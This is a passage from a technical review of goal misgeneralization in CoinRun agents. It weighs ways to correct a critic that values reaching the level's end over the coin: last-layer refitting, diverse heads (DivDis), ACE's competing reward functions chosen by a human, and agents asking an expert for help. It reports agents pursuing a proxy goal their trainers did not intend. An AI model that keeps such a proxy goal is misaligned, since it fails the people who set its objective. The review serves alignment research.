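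A reading is probably most useful when training includes some mismatches but not enough to make the agent reliable. The critic's dependence on the coin might then change gradually before the agent's behaviour does, and the four edited versions would show how far it had changed. There is little evidence on whether readings give this early warning. Naderi and colleagues tested copies of their critic saved at different points in training and found that the expected-ordering scores rose as the agent became successful at the corresponding tasks. Scores from before the agent had ever completed a task could be noisy.

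## Can a small amount of information after training settle the question?

A small amount of information might correct a critic that relies on the end of the level, if its network still represents the coin. In image classifiers, a few hundred labelled examples have largely corrected this kind of mistake, sometimes even when the two features always coincided in training. Other methods need only a handful of labels or a single choice by a human, but they also need unlabelled pictures in which the features do not coincide. Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on a critic.

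| Method | Information needed | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the last layer | Correct outputs for states in which the features come apart | Someone who already knows the proxy |
| Train several heads that disagree | Unlabelled states in which the features come apart, then a few correct outputs | Someone with access to new states, who need not know the proxy |
| Form competing reward functions | Unrewarded levels with moved coins, then a choice between two functions | A human overseer makes the choice |
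| Ask an expert | A correct action each time the agent asks | An expert who is present while the agent acts |

### Refitting the last layer

Refitting chooses new values for $w$ and $b$ in a critic's last layer, $V = w \cdot h + b$, and keeps the earlier layers fixed. In the earlier example, the output weights were $(2, 0)$ and a coin changed the activations $h$ by $(0, 3)$, so the coin had no effect on the output. Refitting could change the second weight to 3.3, and the coin would then add about 10 points to the output.

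If the coin leaves every activation unchanged, no choice of weights can make the output depend on it. A very small change is also a problem. If the coin changes one activation by only 0.1, that activation needs a weight of 100 to change the output by 10 points, and random variation of 0.05 in the activation would then shift the output by 5 points.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this method on classifiers. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset with equal numbers of every combination of the two features. In the Waterbirds benchmark, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background (water or land) matches the bird in 95 per cent of training images. Refitting the last layer on about 500 images raised the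 network's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent.

This is an easier case than CoinRun, because the background didn't match the bird in about 240 of the 4,795 training images. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a network without those images. Refitting still raised its worst accuracy from 31.9 to 89.9 per cent.

But the network may have learned about birds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs it had already trained on, rather than from Waterbirds. Refitting an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds gave 88.7 per cent. The table gives the same comparison for networks that started from random weights, using images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a second object below it. The last column shows the result of refitting a network that had trained only on the top digit.

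| Always matched in training | Worst accuracy after refitting | Same, without training on the lower object |
|---|---|---|
| Digit above another digit | 99% | 92.5% |
| Digit above clothing | similar to the next column | 92.1% |
| Digit above a car or truck | similar to the next column | 61.4% |

All three networks had scored 0 per cent before refitting. Training on the perfectly matched pairs clearly improved the features available for refitting only in the dataset that paired two digits. With clothing, features learned from digits alone worked about as well as those learned from the matched pairs, and with vehicles neither set of features was much use. When as few as 1 per cent of training images broke the pattern, refitting recovered the lower object well in all three datasets.

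So the result can extend to a perfect correlation, but only if the network has suitable features for some other reason, such as earlier training or a resemblance between the two objects. A CoinRun network starts from random weights, and a coin doesn't look much like a wall. The network's early layers probably preserve some trace of the coin, but it would take an experiment to find out whether that trace reaches the last hidden layer.

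Refitting more of the network doesn't solve the problem if the new dataset is small. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the small balanced Waterbirds set, accuracy on the worst group was only 35.6 per cent.

For a critic, the small dataset would pair states with the returns that followed them. It should include both level ends without coins and coins placed elsewhere, since either kind alone can leave part of the mistake uncorrected. The returns also have to come from states where the agent can't run past the coin, or the critic will correctly learn that the coin is worth little to this agent.

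Refitting the critic would not by itself make the agent fetch coins. If training resumed on ordinary levels, the old and new critics would give the actor the same advantage estimates. Refitting could change what the actor learns only in levels where the two critics disagree.

Another option is to continue training the whole network on new levels. This may not work, because the early preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents often survived a second stage of training. However, in the stages without distractors, the old goal object was absent, so the agents had no chance to learn that it no longer gave a reward. The result shows that rewarding a new goal can leave an old preference intact, but not that direct counterexamples would fail.

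### Training heads that disagree

Refitting requires someone to know which features to separate. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, avoid this by training one network with several output layers, called heads, that share the layers below them. Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

1. Every head learns to give the correct labels on the training data.
2. On unlabelled images from the new setting, a penalty makes the heads' predictions more independent of each other.
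3. The method finds the new images on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them.
4. The head that gets the most of these right becomes the final classifier.

The penalty for two heads with predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ is their mutual information,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_1, \hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big)$$

which is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work as well. A head could then reverse the other head's answer on every new image while using exactly the same feature. An optional second penalty stops a head from giving the same answer for every new image.

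Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation in the labelled data. With two heads, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Training more networks in the usual way didn't help because they tended to learn the same feature. DivDis with 4 labels did better than last-layer refitting with 128.

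DivDis worked even on the digits and vehicles, where refitting had largely failed. It reached an average accuracy of over 75 per cent, while the other methods tested did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that the penalty also changes the shared layers, so the network can develop features that ordinary training neglects. The unlabelled images therefore have to be available while the heads are learning, and only the labels can be added after training.

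*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the choice of unlabelled images matters a great deal. DivDis worked best when the two features agreed in half of the images. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement, worked best when the features never agreed. Other mixes lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. If the features always coincide in the unlabelled images too, both methods should do no better than chance. Using the second-best network architecture or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement.

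In CoinRun, therefore, unlabelled data from more ordinary levels would be useless, however many there were. The data would need to come from levels where the coin has been moved, although nobody would have to record the rewards.

A critic would also need a different penalty, because it outputs a number instead of a class. The penalty could compare how the heads' outputs change when the coin moves and everything else stays the same. Penalising any correlation between the outputs would discourage the heads from agreeing even when they should. For example, a coin-based head and an end-based head should both give a low value just before a fatal buzzsaw.

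Choosing between two critic heads could take very few episodes. At the end of a level with no coin there, the coin-based head predicts 0 and the end-based head predicts 10, so one episode is enough. A coin in the middle of the level might require more. If the heads predict 10 and 5 and individual returns have a standard deviation of 4, a single return would be closer to the wrong head's prediction about 27 per cent of the time, and the average of ten returns about 2 per cent of the time.

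*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) is the closest later method to this one. It applies a similar idea to reward models, which are networks that score outputs according to people's preferences. It keeps several heads and gives more weight to those that best fit a few labelled examples, without further training. Like a critic, a reward model outputs a score, but it doesn't learn from its own estimates for later states. Each head of a multi-head critic would probably have to bootstrap from its own estimates, because a shared target would make the heads more alike.

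### Two reward functions for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea of competing hypotheses to CoinRun. Their agent uses ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), and its hypotheses are reward functions, not critics. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, where it received the real reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward information. It mostly moved right, and it saved its observations from the first 50 steps of each level.

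ACE compared this new data with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A human could then look at two pictures, each showing a situation that one of the functions scored highly, and provide a single bit of information by choosing the correct one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function in place of the real reward.

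Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two functions without a human choosing between them. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves and jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

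With 50,000 levels, chance differences between levels would shift each figure by only about 0.2 percentage points. Scores could vary much more between training runs, but Armstrong and colleagues report only one score per agent. They also show the ACE agent going back for a coin in a level where the standard agent keeps jumping against the wall.

The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the reward function, because the comparison doesn't include an agent trained on moved coins with the real reward. Such an agent would show how many coins a well-trained player can collect.

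The prudent agent may score lower partly because of how the game works. If touching the coin ends the episode, an agent that takes a mid-level coin can no longer earn the reward for reaching the end. To earn both rewards, it has to run past the coin, touch the end and come back, which gives it more chances to die.

The main gap is that Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how ACE generates the two reward functions. They say it uses unlabelled data and diversification, but they call the algorithm proprietary, and the lead author worked at the company Aligned AI. Other researchers therefore can't reproduce the result from the paper or check whether the method relied on choices specific to CoinRun. This gap matters because the human's single bit is useful only if one of the two functions is correct.

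The 50 exploration levels may also have shown mostly one kind of mismatch, with more coins away from the end than ends without a coin. The saved pictures covered only the first 50 steps, so in longer levels they would have stopped before the end. Pictures of coins away from the end would not distinguish a function that rewards the end alone from one that requires both the coin and the end. The human could still use them to reject both functions in favour of one that rewards the coin.

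The approach of Armstrong and colleagues suggests a way to correct a critic, though they didn't examine one. Once a human has chosen the reward function, that function can supply rewards in any number of levels with moved coins, and the critic can learn from these as it would from mismatches in ordinary training. Any mistakes in the chosen function would carry over into the critic's targets.

### Asking an expert for help

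An agent could also keep its mistaken preference but ask for help whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions this option for cases where no level available before deployment distinguishes the proxy from the goal. This approach depends on the agent asking before it has passed the coin.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this in CoinRun. The researchers trained one PPO agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 moved-coin levels for each method of deciding when to ask for help. Whenever the agent asked, the expert chose its next action.

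With the simplest methods, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. It collected more coins with each of these methods than it did alone, but it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help came earlier.

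The researchers also tried an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those seen in training. It barely improved on the uncertainty methods when applied to the raw pictures. When applied to the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer, it did about as well as asking at random, and its requests did not correlate with the appearance of a mid-level coin.

To find out what was possible, they trained two further networks directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when to ask. One received the picture and the other received the first agent's activations. Both easily beat all the other methods, but they asked at different times:

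| Input to the network | Asked when a coin was present | Asked when no coin was present |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The network with access to the activations tended to make requests near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If they are right and the critic uses the same layer, refitting the critic's last layer could not make it respond to coins.

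This evidence is suggestive, but asking near ledges worked so well that using a weak signal about the coin may have improved the network's performance very little. A more direct test would be to train a probe on the same activations to predict whether the picture contains a coin. This would take little compute and would show whether refitting is worth trying.

A critic that relies on the end of the level to predict reward would signal the need for help too late. Its estimates stay consistent as the agent runs past a coin. The predicted reward fails to arrive only at the empty end of the level, and even there each one-step residual is tiny. The expert's help in these experiments also left the agent's network unchanged, so the agent would need the same help in the next level.

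Later work has not found a dependable rule for when to ask. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, with agents that could also take control back from the expert. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policy.

Danesh and colleagues also propose a way to choose between methods before an expert is available. They train a weaker agent on fewer levels, then have the original agent act as the expert on the training levels. This simulates an agent that lacks skill. The simulation would be less useful for CoinRun, because the original agent has the same mistaken preference as the weaker one and the training levels contain no moved coins. A method could do well in it without asking for help at a coin.
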